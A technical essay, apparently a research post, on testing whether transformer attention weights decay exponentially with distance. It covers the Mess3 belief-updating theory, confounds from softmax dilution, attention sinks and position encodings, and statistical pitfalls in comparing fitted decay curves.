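The plot should also show α, for instance by colour. At *x* = 0.15, the least-squares factor falls from 0.53 at α = 0.2 to 0.47 at 0.6 and 0.30 at 0.8, while the derived factor stays at 0.55. Comparing models with equal *x* and different α would therefore distinguish the two accounts, most clearly at high α, where the geometry is already known to deviate.

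Some of the points would be more informative than others. With *x* = 0.25 and α = 0.6, a token one step back changes the forecast for the next token by about 0.7 percentage points, and a token two steps back changes it by less than 0.2. Learning such small weights accurately would barely reduce the training loss, so if a slope that relies on them missed the prediction, that could be only weak evidence against the theory. With *x* = 0.05, the weight on a source declines slowly. It is still 27% of its first-step value eight tokens later, and a decline that gradual could have other causes.

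The February 2025 text has no plot of this kind. It shows the agreement in figures, without fitted slopes, a numerical error for the attention weights or the number of random seeds. It describes a separate model for each pair of settings in the sweep, which suggests one run per pair. The figures make a factor near 0.55 credible for the model they show, but they don't show how far the factor strays from 1 − 3*x* over the sweep or between runs.

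### When the influence has to alternate

Above *x* = 1/3 the eigenvalue is negative, and the theory makes a prediction that doesn't depend on measuring a slope precisely.

Take *x* = 0.5, the largest value that Mess3 allows. The process now never stays where it is. It always moves, to each of the other two states with probability 1/2. If it was in state 0 one step ago, it can't be there now. If it was there two steps ago, it has an even chance of having come back, which is more than the one in three that an observer would otherwise assume. The decay factor is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and with α = 0.6 a token 0 adds the following to the probability of state 0:

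| Distance from the token | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 0.267 | −0.133 | 0.067 | −0.033 | 0.017 |

Attention weights can't be negative, so if the vector for token 0 points towards the corner of state 0, it does so at every distance. The head can't reverse its direction only at odd distances.

Position vectors can't reverse the direction of a token's contribution, even though they could distinguish odd positions from even ones. The model adds them to the token vectors before the first layer. This addition can shift a token's contribution by a fixed amount at each position, but reversing its direction would require multiplication.

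A one-head model can still make some of the corrections. The embedding can supply the correction for the current token, and the head can supply those at odd distances, which all point away from the token's corner. The first correction the model would then miss is the one at distance 2. The theory therefore predicts a partial failure, and Piotrowski and colleagues found that at *x* = 0.5 the one-head models captured the belief states only incompletely and made forecasts that were further from optimal.

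With a second head, the geometry came close to the true belief states. The two heads' value output vectors pointed in opposite directions. In the researchers' derived solution, one head attends at even distances and the other at odd distances, and each head's weight is multiplied by (−0.5)² = 0.25 every two tokens. The researchers scaled each head's average attention by the length of its vectors, then subtracted one head's scaled attention from the other's. The difference followed the predicted alternating pattern.

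The equations determine only the difference between the positive and negative heads' contributions. Suppose the required values at distances 1 and 2 are −0.5 and 0.25. The positive head can contribute 0 and 0.25 while the negative head contributes 0.5 and 0, but both heads can also contribute 0.1 more at each distance, since the extra amounts cancel. Some overlap is unavoidable because a softmax never gives an unmasked position a weight of exactly zero. The measured profile of a single head may therefore not be exponential even if the theory is correct.

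The second head might have helped only because it added capacity, which can be tested by looking at how the benefit varies with *x*. In the theory, one head is enough when *x* is below 1/3, and the detailed match at *x* = 0.15 came from a one-head model. Above 1/3 the benefit of a second head should appear slowly. At *x* = 0.4 and α = 0.6, the token two steps back changes the next-token forecast by less than 0.1 percentage points, so ignoring it barely worsens the forecast. At *x* = 0.5 it changes the forecast by 1.3 points. The paper charts how far the forecasts of models with different numbers of heads and layers are from optimal, and reports that one layer with two heads was enough at every setting. A curve of the second head's benefit against *x* that stayed flat up to 1/3 and then rose would be more direct evidence against the capacity explanation.

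### Models with more layers

In a deeper model, if the first layer follows the derived curve, later layers cannot all repeat it. Suppose a first-layer head sums earlier tokens with weights proportional to 0.55ⁿ, where *n* is the number of steps back, and a second-layer head sums those results in the same way. Leaving the MLP aside, a token *n* steps back then reaches the query by *n* + 1 routes, so its total influence is proportional to (*n* + 1) × 0.55ⁿ, which is 1, 1.10, 0.91 and 0.67 for distances 0 to 3. The previous token would count for more than the current one, which is wrong for this source.

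In the abstract of the version for the machine-learning conference ICML 2025, Piotrowski and colleagues say that the first attention layer makes the constrained update and later layers only refine it. The derivation predicts a decay rate only for the first layer, not for the second, where the value output vectors already mix information from many tokens. A second-layer head that attended only to the previous position, for example, would not conflict with the derivation.

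Even the first layer is less constrained when other layers follow it. In a one-layer model, attention runs only once, so the model can't use any information from earlier tokens that this step leaves out. With more layers, the model could gather that information over several steps, and the first layer's weights could move away from (1 − 3*x*)ⁿ without making predictions much worse. The slope plot would be worth repeating for multi-layer models, using only first-layer heads.

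### The pattern came before the theory

Piotrowski and colleagues say in the paper that they observed weights of about (1 − 3*x*)ⁿ, and that this agreement, along with other similarities, encouraged them to assume that attention implements the constrained update. In the abstract of a workshop version, *Constrained Belief Updating and Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues follow the same order, first finding the process that forms the fractals and then connecting it to the equations. In the lay summary for ICML, however, Piotrowski and colleagues contrast predicting a model's internal mechanisms with observing them after the fact.

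The objection is reasonable for the basic decay result. Nobody adjusted 0.55 to fit the weights, but people who have seen the weights can try several formulas until one gives the right number. That is easy with a single value of *x* but hard with many, which is another reason to want the slopes for the whole sweep.

The two-head result supports the formula better than more agreement at *x* = 0.15 would, because it tests the same formula, with no new parameter, in a range where the original pattern cannot exist. An exponential fitted to models with *x* below 1/3 would not predict that one head should stop being enough above that value. The rival factor 1 − 2*x* does even worse, because it is zero at *x* = 0.5 and so predicts that earlier tokens are useless there and a second head makes no difference.

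I wouldn't call it a prediction in the strict sense, because the paper doesn't say whether the researchers wrote it down before they trained the two-head models. The experiment also can't settle which sum the attention layer computes, because one head fails and two recover under either account. The least-squares factor also changes sign at *x* = 1/3, and at *x* = 0.5 and α = 0.6 it is −0.42 instead of −0.5. The experiment supports the claim that the eigenvalue determines the sign of a token's influence, but testing the exact rate requires the comparison of slopes.

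The theory's wrong signs at the first two positions count in its favour here, because equations adjusted to fit everything already observed would probably have matched those signs too.

Simplex has since recorded a prediction about decay rates before running the experiment. The training data would combine two independent Mess3 processes, with eigenvalues 0.7 and 0.3. The information should separate into two heads, with attention weights multiplied by 0.7 per token in one head and by 0.3 in the other.

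## Measuring attention by distance and ruling out decay that training did not produce

Piotrowski and colleagues could run their models on every possible ten-token input. Nobody can do that with a language model, so researchers have to choose which texts, heads and positions to measure and what to average. Some of these choices make measured attention decline with distance even in a head that treats every token alike.

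This procedure avoids the commonest mistakes:

1. Take many texts of equal length, similar to what the model learned from, without padding (filler tokens that bring short texts up to length).
2. Record the weights of each head separately, along with the text, the query position and the key position.
3. Fix either the key or the query. To fix the query, use one set of query positions for all distances, late enough that every query can reach the longest distance.
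4. Find the attention sinks and report their share of the weight separately.
5. Fit each head before averaging over heads, and show the spread between texts and between heads.

### One head, three profiles

Consider a head that spreads its attention evenly. Counting positions from 0, the query at position *i* can attend to *i* + 1 positions and gives each of them 1/(*i* + 1). A key at position *t* is at distance *d* from the query at position *t* + *d*, so its weight is

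$$A_{t+d,\,t} = \frac{1}{t+d+1}$$

This is the uniform-attention baseline, and it has no parameters to fit. The table shows three ways to measure the head on a 512-token text.

| Distance | 1 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last query only | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 | 0.0020 |
| Key at position 10 only | 0.0833 | 0.0476 | 0.0090 | 0.0020 |
| Mean over all available queries | 0.0114 | 0.0077 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |

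With the query fixed, the profile is flat, as it should be for a head that attends equally to every available position. With the key fixed, the weight falls by a factor of 42 because each later query spreads its attention over more positions. The ordinary average falls almost sixfold. At distance 1, it includes early queries, which give large weights to their few available positions. At distance 500, it includes only the last twelve queries, which spread their attention over the most positions.

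Fixing the key is still valid because it shows how a token's share of attention changes as the text continues, which is what the Mess3 derivation predicts. But the resulting profile has to be compared with the baseline. Fixing the query instead keeps the softmax denominator constant, so dilution can't cause a slope, but each distance then corresponds to a different key, with its own position and content.

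Another approach is to move the query away while keeping the key and everything before it the same. The filler experiment in *Stateful Reasoning via Insight Replay* does this, moving the answer up to 40% further from an intermediate conclusion. The conclusion's raw score fell by 19.2% in the last layer of Qwen3-8B and by 3.3% in the last global-attention layer of Gemma-4-31B. These percentages are hard to interpret because adding a constant to every score changes them but leaves the attention weights the same. The change in the conclusion's score matters only relative to changes in other tokens' scores. A 40% increase in distance is also too small to identify a curve.

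### What the baseline can pass for

For the key at position 10, the baseline is 1/(11 + *d*). A doubling of the distance from 1 to 2 leaves 92% of the weight. Doublings from 4, 16 and 64 leave 79%, 63% and 54%, and the figure approaches 50%, which is what a power law with exponent 1 gives at every doubling. On a log-log plot, the steepness at distance *d* is

$$\frac{d}{t+d+1}$$

or 0.08 at distance 1, 0.5 at distance 11 and 0.9 at distance 100. Someone who fits one power law across that range will get an exponent somewhere in between, depending mostly on which distances they chose. With the distances 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128, a straight line through the logarithms gives an exponent of 0.51 and an R² of 0.93 (R² is the share of the variance that a curve accounts for). An exponential fitted to the same eight points has an R² of 0.90. Either result would look respectable in a paper, and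 this head has learned nothing.

For keys late in a long text, the baseline looks like an exponential instead. As long as *d* is small compared with *t*,

$$\frac{1}{t+d+1} \approx \frac{1}{t+1}\, e^{-d/(t+1)}$$

If attention is spread evenly over all tokens so far, a key at position 500 keeps 83% of its starting weight after 100 more tokens. An exponential with a decay length of 501 gives nearly the same figure, 82%. If the fitted decay length grows with the position of the key, the decay may therefore come from averaging over more tokens rather than from training.

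Uniform attention can also be mistaken for the predicted decay in the small Mess3 models. Under uniform attention, the weight on the fifth token of a ten-token sequence would fall by factors of 0.86, 0.88, 0.89 and 0.90 as the query moves on from the sixth token. For a model trained with *x* = 0.05, the derived factor is 0.85, so telling the two apart requires accurate weights or a longer context. At *x* = 0.15, the derived factor is 0.55, far below the factors for uniform attention.

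### Comparing a model with the baseline

If the uniform baseline, which has no adjustable parameters, fits a language model's averaged profile better than both a power law and an exponential, the profile gives no reason to think that the model learned either curve. This holds even if the power law fits better than the exponential. A score that penalises extra parameters, such as the Akaike information criterion (AIC), would favour the baseline even more.

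The researcher might then check how much of the variance in the logarithm of the weights is due to the query's position alone, and find the same share, say 28%, in the trained model and in a freshly initialised one. This match would suggest, but not prove, that the decline comes from the softmax dividing attention among more and more positions, which happens with or without training.

The matching percentages would support that conclusion less than they appear to. The logarithm of a weight is the score minus the logarithm of the denominator:

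$$\ln A_{i,j} = s_{i,j} - \ln Z_i, \qquad Z_i = \sum_{j' \le i} e^{s_{i,j'}}$$

If an untrained head gave every token the same score, query position would explain all of the variance. A share of 28% would mean that the untrained model's random scores vary a good deal. For query-key pairs drawn evenly from a long text, ln(*i* + 1) has a variance of about 0.25, so random scores with a standard deviation of 0.8 would reduce query position's share to roughly 28%.

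In the untrained model, the remaining 72% of the variance would be noise from random weights. In the trained model, it could include the effects of token content and a real preference for nearby tokens. The statistic only separates query position from everything else, so it can't show how much of the rest depends on distance. Measuring that would require holding the query position fixed and calculating how much of the variance is explained by distance in each model.

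Attention averaged over heads can also be close to uniform when the individual heads are not, because a head that attends to the previous token and another that attends to the start of the text can offset each other.

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) measures how long a prompt's trace lasts in a model's internal state when the same continuation follows different prompts. The trace fades approximately as a power law, and in untrained networks the dilution from uniform attention is enough to produce this. The fading is slow in those networks because later tokens relay the prompt's information through the layers. Training suppresses this relay within about a billion tokens and brings the network close to pure dilution. In a trained Qwen model, first-layer attention oscillates around 1/*t*, where *t* is the length of the text so far. But the paper also reports that attention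 weights are not a reliable measure of how the trace fades, so a trained and an untrained model could have similar attention profiles and still differ in how much of the prompt's trace survives.

### How the denominator brings in absolute position

The baseline is the extreme case of a more general effect. Suppose that a head's scores depend only on distance, so that $s_{i,j} = f(i-j)$. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, point out that the weights still depend on where the query stands:

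$$A_{i,j} = \frac{e^{f(i-j)}}{Z_i}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_{d=0}^{i} e^{f(d)}$$

The numerator depends only on distance, but the denominator gains a term with each new position. The size of the resulting distortion depends on whether the sum in the denominator converges. With an exponential factor of 0.55 per token, the sum comes within 1% of its limit of 2.22 by the eighth token. With a power law, $e^{f(d)} = 1/(1+d)$, the sum grows without limit, rising from 3.0 at position 10 to 7.5 at position 1,000. Between those positions, the weight on a fixed key falls by a factor of 2.5 on top of the decay in the scores. Dilution therefore distorts a power-law head over much longer texts than an exponential one.

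Ruscio and colleagues looked for such traces of absolute position in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, using 64 Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens. They first fitted a regression with a free value for each distance, then added the query and key positions and measured how much the fit improved. In the larger of the two Llama models they analysed most closely, adding the positions raised R² by 0.296 for the first five query positions, 0.080 for the next seven and 0.032 for the thirteen after that. When they removed the causal mask, so that every query's denominator covered the whole passage, the gain for the first five positions dropped to 0.114. By this measure, the mask accounted for 62% of the effect at those positions in this model, compared with 80% in Qwen and 49% in Mistral.

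The experiment shows that the mask matters, but it doesn't isolate the direct effect in the equation. The paper defines the effect on the raw scores, and within a layer the denominator acts only on the weights, which are computed after the scores. Removing the mask can therefore change the scores only by changing what earlier layers pass on. Anyone measuring a profile should leave out roughly the first 25 query positions, where the traces were strongest, and report results for several ranges of query position instead of pooling them.

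### Sinks, padding and averages over texts

An attention sink can make an exponential decline seem to level off and then turn upwards. Suppose the first token receives half of every query's attention in a 512-token text. If positions are counted from 0, the first token is at distance *d* only from the query at position *d*. There are 512 − *d* queries with a token at that distance, so the first token adds 0.5/(512 − *d*) to their average. That is 0.001 at distance 10, 0.002 at 256 and 0.042 at 500.

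A sink also weakens dilution. If its exponentiated score is a thousand times an ordinary token's, an ordinary token's weight falls by only 8% when the number of ordinary tokens grows from 10 to 100. Without the sink, it would fall by 90%. The baseline should therefore give the sink its measured share of attention and divide the rest evenly among the ordinary tokens, rather than treat all tokens equally.

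A sink may pull a model's attention far from the baseline. In Dangal and Shakya's three models, the mean weights at a distance of 80 tokens are between 0.0011 and 0.0021, while even attention over 80 tokens would give 0.0125. Dangal and Shakya suggest that the difference goes to specific positions, such as a sink. The gap is evidence against uniform attention, but not evidence of decay, since a sink lowers the weight of every other token, near or far.

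Excluding position 0 won't always remove the sink. Ruscio and colleagues moved the special token that marks the beginning of a text to position 8 in Llama and Mistral. The sink moved with it, with weights of 0.92 and 0.94 in the strongest heads. When they put an uncommon word at position 0 instead, the weight there fell below 0.05 in Llama and below 0.40 in Mistral. Qwen adds no such token, and its sink is on whatever token comes first. A safer method is to compute each key's average weight over all later queries and look for outliers. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) applies a threshold to this average, but only for the first token.

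Training produces the sinks, though it seems to build on an existing difference between positions. A query that averages many random vectors gets a smaller result than one that averages few, so the first position stands out before any training. When *Transformers Are Born Biased* corrected this difference in size at initialisation, sinks formed less readily during training.

Padding is easier to deal with, but it can go unnoticed. Lu first reported a power law for GPT-2-medium from data in which padding filled an average of 84% of the 512 positions. Without the padding, a stretched exponential fit best.

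Averages over texts can mislead even when every text is clean. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?*, describe a head in Google's language model Gemma 7B that attends to the previous token when it is an apostrophe and to the beginning-of-text token otherwise. Over many texts, the head's mean weight at distance 1 would mostly reflect how often apostrophes occur, and very few queries would have a weight near that mean. The mean alone can't distinguish this head from one that always gives the previous token a similar small weight, but quartiles across queries would.

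### Encodings that supply the decay

ALiBi's penalty, with slope *m*, multiplies the attention weight by $e^{-m}$ for each additional token of distance. The Ohio State University lecture notes *Transformers and Memory* give the slope as $m = 2^{-8h/H}$ for head *h* out of *H*. With eight heads, the slopes run from 1/2 to 1/256, so the decay lengths run from 2 to 256 tokens. Finding exponential decay in such a model shows only the effect of this built-in penalty.

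A researcher who averaged over the heads first would reject exponential decay even in a model where every head follows it. If the content scores are equal and the query is far into a long text, the mean weight of the eight heads keeps 54% of its value when the distance doubles from 4 to 8, and 50%, 49% and 46% over the next three doublings. The eight exact exponentials average to roughly a power law with exponent 1 because their decay lengths are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale.

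The model in *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) has a gate that discounts older tokens at each step. In the simplest version, each head has a constant gate *g*, which gives it a decay length of −1/ln *g* tokens. The initial decay lengths are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale between a chosen minimum and maximum, so with a range of 10 to 10,000 tokens, four heads would start at 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Starting every gate at one half instead, a decay length of 1.44 tokens, worked extremely badly. An orderly range of decay lengths in the trained model could be left over from the logarithmic spacing, so the starting values belong in the same plot as the trained ones.

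Other encodings learn the shape during training. The T5 family of models learns a separate bias for each distance, except that far distances share one value, so its positional factor must level off beyond some distance however the model trains. KERPLE, from Chi and colleagues, can learn a power-law or a stretched-exponential factor.

*Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (Singh, Mishra and Raut, 2026) compares what a one-head model can learn with different position encodings. The model has to copy the token a fixed number of places before the last one. It was trained on sequences of 8 to 16 tokens and tested on sequences of up to 48. With ALiBi, the model copied the immediately preceding token with about 97% accuracy, but the token two places back with only 11–13%, where guessing gives 5%. ALiBi's penalty always favours nearer tokens, so it can't single out the second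 one. The model learned both offsets with the T5-style bias and with RoPE, the rotary encoding that most current language models use in some form.

The model with learned position vectors, the encoding used in the Mess3 models, also learned the task, but its accuracy fell close to chance at lengths it had not seen in training. The head kept attending to a fixed position inside the training range. An attention profile from such a model means little beyond its training lengths.

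The same experiment isolates dilution from distance. For a target three places back, Singh and colleagues fit its weight in the RoPE model with

$$a(L) = \frac{1}{1.00 + 0.0096\,(L-1)}$$

where *L* is the sequence length. The formula gives 0.87 at 16 tokens and 0.69 at 48, although the target is three places back in both cases. Even attention would replace 0.0096 by 1 and give 1/*L*, so the constant measures how strongly the head holds out against the other positions.

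### Whether RoPE causes decay

RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and turns every pair, like a clock hand, by an angle proportional to the token's position. Both the query and the key turn, so position affects their score only through the distance between the two tokens. The fastest pair turns by 1 radian per token and the slowest by about 1/10,000 of a radian.

"RoFormer: Enhanced Transformer with Rotary Position Embedding" introduced RoPE and argued in its favour that scores shrink as distance grows. The argument works if the query and key are the same constant vector. Each pair of dimensions then contributes the cosine of its rotation angle, and the cosines, which all equal 1 at distance 0, diverge as distance grows. With four pairs that turn by 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per token, the sum is 4.0 at distance 0, 1.7 at distance 10, 1.6 at 100 and 1.1 at 1,000.

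Barbero and colleagues object that real queries and keys aren't constant vectors. In the example, a model that rotated its keys in advance by the equivalent of ten tokens would get the sum of 4.0 at distance 10 instead of distance 0. More generally, they prove that for any query and any distance, some key scores highest at exactly that distance. They also prove that random queries and keys with normally distributed entries have an expected score of zero at every distance. Rotating such a key gives another equally likely key, so RoPE creates no average trend with distance.

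*Round and Round We Go!* measured the size of each rotated pair of coordinates in Gemma 7B's queries and keys over ten quotations from Shakespeare. The slow pairs, which barely turn over short distances, were the largest on average in every layer. A few heads relied on the fast pairs instead, including one in the first layer that attended to the current token and another that attended to the previous one. So where a sharp dependence on distance appeared, training had built it from frequencies that most heads barely used. Llama 3.1 8B gave consistent results.

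In another experiment, they trained two-billion-parameter models in which the slowest quarter of the pairs didn't turn. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of prediction error, was 4.441, against 4.463 with full RoPE. The difference is small, but if RoPE were useful because of a slow decline over thousands of tokens, removing the slowest rotations should have raised perplexity.

These results refute the claim that RoPE imposes decay, but they don't show that attention heads with RoPE don't decay. A pair's size only limits how much it can contribute to a score, and random vectors aren't distributed like those in a trained model. A RoPE model could still learn exponential decay, which would be more informative than exponential decay in an ALiBi model because RoPE permits so many other shapes.

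### Training on top of an imposed curve

Even when designers fix a penalty, the measured decline can differ from it. Hegazy and colleagues trained a forecasting model on weather data with a power-law factor of exponent 1 in every layer, then computed the attention weights with and without this penalty. Without it, attention in the first layer depended little on time. The last layer still strongly favoured recent inputs, and it gave no weight to later inputs even though nothing prevented it. With the penalty included, the total decline was steeper than the penalty alone would produce.

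They take this as strong evidence that forecasting needs a recency bias. But in another experiment, they let the model learn the strength of the penalty, which fell steadily throughout training, and they had to lower the learning rate quickly to keep it from reaching zero. They attribute the fall to overfitting. Whatever the cause, the learned scores and the learned penalty moved in opposite directions, so a researcher should report the two separately. These results come from weather and electricity data, so a language model might behave differently.

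### Controls

To measure how attention varies with distance before training, the researcher initialises the same architecture several times at random and runs the same texts through the same analysis. According to *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026), attention in a wide network starts out approximately uniform because the raw scores are close to zero. Deeper layers are less predictable. *LayerNorm Induces Recency Bias in Transformer Decoders* (2025) traces a preference for recent tokens to the causal mask combined with layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector. Earlier theory that left out some parts of a real layer had found a preference for early tokens. Because these theoretical results conflict, it is better to measure the untrained profile than to assume it.

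Decay can exist before training and grow during it, in which case the quantity to explain is the change. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, 2026) studies models that alternate ordinary attention with attention restricted to a short window. In the window layers, neighbouring outputs resemble each other before training because they average many of the same tokens. With a window of 64, two adjacent outputs share 63 tokens. The resemblance fades with distance, and training strengthens this effect. Dawes and colleagues also separate four ranges of query position and find that the corresponding effect in ordinary attention weakens as the text gets longer.

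For the Mess3 models, the sweep over *x* is a stronger control, since neither the architecture nor the initialisation depends on *x*.

The uniform baseline should cover exactly the same queries, keys and texts as the measured profile, and leave out the same positions. Otherwise the two can differ just because they were computed on different data.

Nearby words tend to be related, so a head that matches content could show a decline with distance without using position at all. Shuffling the tokens breaks these relations, so a decline that came from the text disappears. Any decline that remains comes from position, though training may still have produced it. In Ruscio and colleagues' smallest Llama model, the traces of absolute position were about the same size on random tokens (0.011–0.013) as on natural text (0.012). The decline in Piotrowski and colleagues' *x* = 0.15 model would remain after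 shuffling, since its attention weights barely depended on which tokens appeared where.

To isolate the effect of the position encoding in ALiBi, the researcher can set the content scores to zero and compute the profile from the fixed penalty, or add *m* × *d* back to each measured score and see what decline remains. RoPE has no fixed curve to subtract, so Singh and colleagues average the queries and keys over content before the rotation and compute the score of the two averages at each distance. For targets two to five places back, this curve peaked at exactly the right distance. The curve shows how the trained head uses position, so it has to be compared with the same curve from before training. Switching RoPE off in a trained model is not a substitute. When Ruscio and colleagues did that, the traces of absolute position grew by a factor of 2.1 to 3.2, because the rotation had been partly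 masking position information that earlier layers had added to the vectors.

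## Telling an exponential from a power law and other curves

If a head's attention still declines with distance after all these controls, the researcher has to test whether the predicted curve fits the profile better than rival curves do.

### Straight lines and ratios

Taking logarithms turns both main candidates into straight lines:

$$\text{exponential: } \ln P = \ln A_0 - \frac{d}{L} \qquad\qquad \text{power law: } \ln P = \ln A_0 - a \ln d$$

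Exponential decay is a straight line on a log-linear plot, where the attention weight has a logarithmic scale and distance has a linear one. A power law is a straight line on a log-log plot, where both have logarithmic scales.

The same check can be done without a plot by comparing ratios. In a psychology paper on forgetting, Anderson and Tweney (1997) give the example of a power curve that loses 40% between times 1 and 2 but only 26% between times 2 and 3. An exponential would lose 40% both times.

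If two heads decay exponentially at rates of 0.5 and 0.05 per token, and each is scaled to a weight of 1 at distance 0, their average weight is 0.779 at distance 1, 0.307 at distance 10 and 0.041 at distance 50. The table shows both ratio checks for this average.

| Distance | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average weight | 0.779 | 0.636 | 0.477 | 0.344 | 0.225 | 0.101 |
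| Share kept over the next token | 82% | 85% | 90% | 94% | 95% | 95% |
| Share kept when the distance doubles | 82% | 75% | 72% | 65% | 45% | 20% |

The second row would be constant for an exponential, and the third row would be constant for a power law. Here the second row rises and the third falls, so the curve is neither. A stretched exponential gives the same pattern, so the ratios can rule out the two simple curves but can't identify the actual one.

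In real data, ratios of neighbouring weights are noisy. An independent error of 5% in each weight becomes an error of about 7% in their ratio, which is more than the gap between a ratio of 90% and one of 95%. Ratios over longer distances, such as eight tokens, are easier to interpret.

### What R² leaves open

Least-squares fitting chooses the parameters that minimise the residual sum of squares (RSS), the total of the squared differences between the curve and the data. The next table gives the R² of an exponential and a power law fitted to the two-head average at distances 1, 2, 4 and so on. The average contains no noise, and neither curve is its true form.

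| Largest distance | Raw weights: exponential | Raw weights: power law | Logged weights: exponential | Logged weights: power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| 32 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

Eleven of the twelve values are at least 0.94. Any smoothly falling curve accounts for most of the variance in any other, because most of the variance comes from the fall itself. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) point out in *Power-law distributions in empirical data* that a low R² is a reason to reject a power law, but a high R² is very weak evidence for one, because wrong curves rarely produce a low value.

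Which curve fits better also depends on the analyst's choices. Up to distance 32, the power law fits the raw weights better, and the exponential fits the logged weights better. A raw fit measures absolute errors, so missing the weight at distance 1 by 10% adds about 1,460 times as much to the total error as missing the weight at distance 64 by 10%. A logged fit counts both misses equally. The raw fit therefore mostly describes nearby tokens, while the logged fit also reflects the tail, including any noise in it.

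The choice between fitting logged and raw attention weights should depend on the noise. Logged weights are appropriate if the spread between documents is a fixed percentage of the weight, and raw weights are appropriate if the spread has the same absolute size at every distance. If the noise falls between these cases, the researcher can divide each squared error by the variance measured at that distance. All the candidate curves need to be compared on the same scale, because a residual sum of squares in logged units is not comparable with one in raw units.

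### Range and plateau

In the table, the power law fits better at short range on either scale, and the exponential fits better once the data reach distance 64. The fast head contributes almost nothing beyond about distance 10, so the slow head alone accounts for a larger share of a longer range. The spacing of the distances has a similar effect. If the fit uses every distance from 1 to 128, half the points lie beyond 64, but if the distances double each time, half the points are at 8 or below.

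Zhang (2026), in *Attention's Gravitational Field*, argues that a power law describes positional decay best, but also that the exponential is nearly identical at short distances and separates only in the tail. Zhang's curve is $(1 + d/r)^{-k}$, with *r* starting at 24 before training. With *k* = 2, as in the law of gravitation that inspired it, the curve is 0.73 at distance 4 and 0.04 at distance 96. An exponential with the same initial slope gives 0.72 and 0.0003. (In Zhang's translation models this factor multiplies the raw score, before the softmax, so the attention weights themselves need not follow it.)

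A constant floor can change the winner as well. On the raw weights up to distance 16, the exponential leaves an RSS of 0.0111 and the power law 0.0032. An exponential with a plateau leaves 0.0010, so allowing a floor moves the win from the power law to a kind of exponential. The fitted floor is 0.22. But the average has no floor at all, as the distances left out of the fit make plain:

| | Distance 32 | Distance 64 |
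|---|---|---|
| Actual average | 0.101 | 0.020 |
| Exponential | 0.033 | 0.001 |
| Power law | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Exponential with plateau | 0.22 | 0.22 |

All three curves fail, and the plateau, which fitted best, is 11 times too high at distance 64. Some profiles level off, for instance when a head spreads part of its attention evenly over all positions. A fair comparison then adds a constant to every candidate curve, including the power law. It also needs data at distances long enough to show the leveling off directly, not just in the fitted curve.

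### AIC and a near tie

Extra parameters always lower the RSS or leave it unchanged. The Akaike information criterion charges for them. With *n* data points, *k* parameters and normally distributed errors of equal size, it is, up to a constant,

$$\text{AIC} = n \ln\!\left(\frac{\text{RSS}}{n}\right) + 2k$$

and the lower value wins. Suppose that a researcher measures a profile at 128 distances. An exponential with two parameters leaves an RSS of 0.0100, and a stretched exponential with three leaves 0.0098. The better fit is worth 128 × ln(0.0100/0.0098) = 2.6 points and the extra parameter costs 2, so the stretched exponential wins by about 0.6. In terms of relative likelihood that is odds of about 1.3 to 1, which is hardly a result. Yet in a table that lists only the winning curve for each head, it would count as much as a win by 60.

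The formula also treats the 128 errors as independent, and they aren't. The weights at distances 40 and 41 come from the same documents, the same queries and mostly the same keys, so a text with an unusual layout raises or lowers both. In the extreme case where errors are identical within blocks of eight distances, the profile would contain only 16 independent errors, and the better fit would contribute 16 × 0.0202 = 0.3 points. With the penalty unchanged, the plain exponential would score better by 1.7 points.

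The larger advantage from a 10% lower RSS shrinks in the same way, from 13.5 points with 128 independent errors to 1.7 with 16. Clauset and colleagues describe a related problem in fitting cumulative distributions, where neighbouring values share most of their data and the usual formula badly understates the error of the fitted slope.

With few data points, AIC's penalty for extra parameters is too small. *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus’ Forgetting Curve* compares curves for four people's retention of learned material, including Hermann Ebbinghaus's results from 1880. Every fit has an R² of at least 0.97. By AIC, a two-parameter power function beats a four-parameter sum of exponentials for Ebbinghaus (−28.8 against −21.3), but the sum of exponentials wins for Dros (−24.5 against −16.6). For Seitz, the two differ by half a point.

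But Ebbinghaus's design has only seven retention intervals. The standard small-sample correction to AIC adds 2*k*(*k* + 1)/(*n* − *k* − 1), where *n* is the number of intervals and *k* is the number of parameters, including the noise variance. This adds 8 points for the power function and 60 for the summed exponentials, which would reverse the Dros result. A curve with four free parameters can fit seven points closely even if it is the wrong curve. The same caution applies to a ten-token Mess3 model, where one source's column has at most nine weights below the diagonal.

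### Keeping documents whole

Three other methods avoid the assumption that distances are independent, because they treat the document as the unit of evidence.

In a held-out comparison, the researcher fits each curve to the average profile of some documents, measures its error on the average profile of the rest, then rotates the groups. A flexible curve that fits the quirks of one group of documents will fit the others less well. Clauset and colleagues describe this cross-validation as a legitimate alternative to their likelihood test.

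Resampling by document, or bootstrapping, shows how consistently the same curve wins. The researcher draws 200 documents with replacement from the original 200, recomputes the profile, refits all the curves and notes which one wins, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. If the stretched exponential wins 600 times and the exponential 400, the data don't clearly favor either curve. Drawing individual distances instead of documents would break up the correlated errors and make the result look more certain than it is. The same thousand fits also give an interval for the decay factor, which is often more useful than knowing which curve wins.

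Both methods deal with sampling noise, which can be made very small. With 10,000 documents, the average profile hardly varies, so whichever curve is least wrong will win on almost every resample. The winning curve can still be false, as it is for the two-head average, which has no noise at all. Extrapolation is a stricter test. The researcher fits each curve to distances up to 64, say, and uses it to predict the weights from 65 to 256. The researcher has to choose the cut-off beforehand, and the far range must be free of attention sinks.

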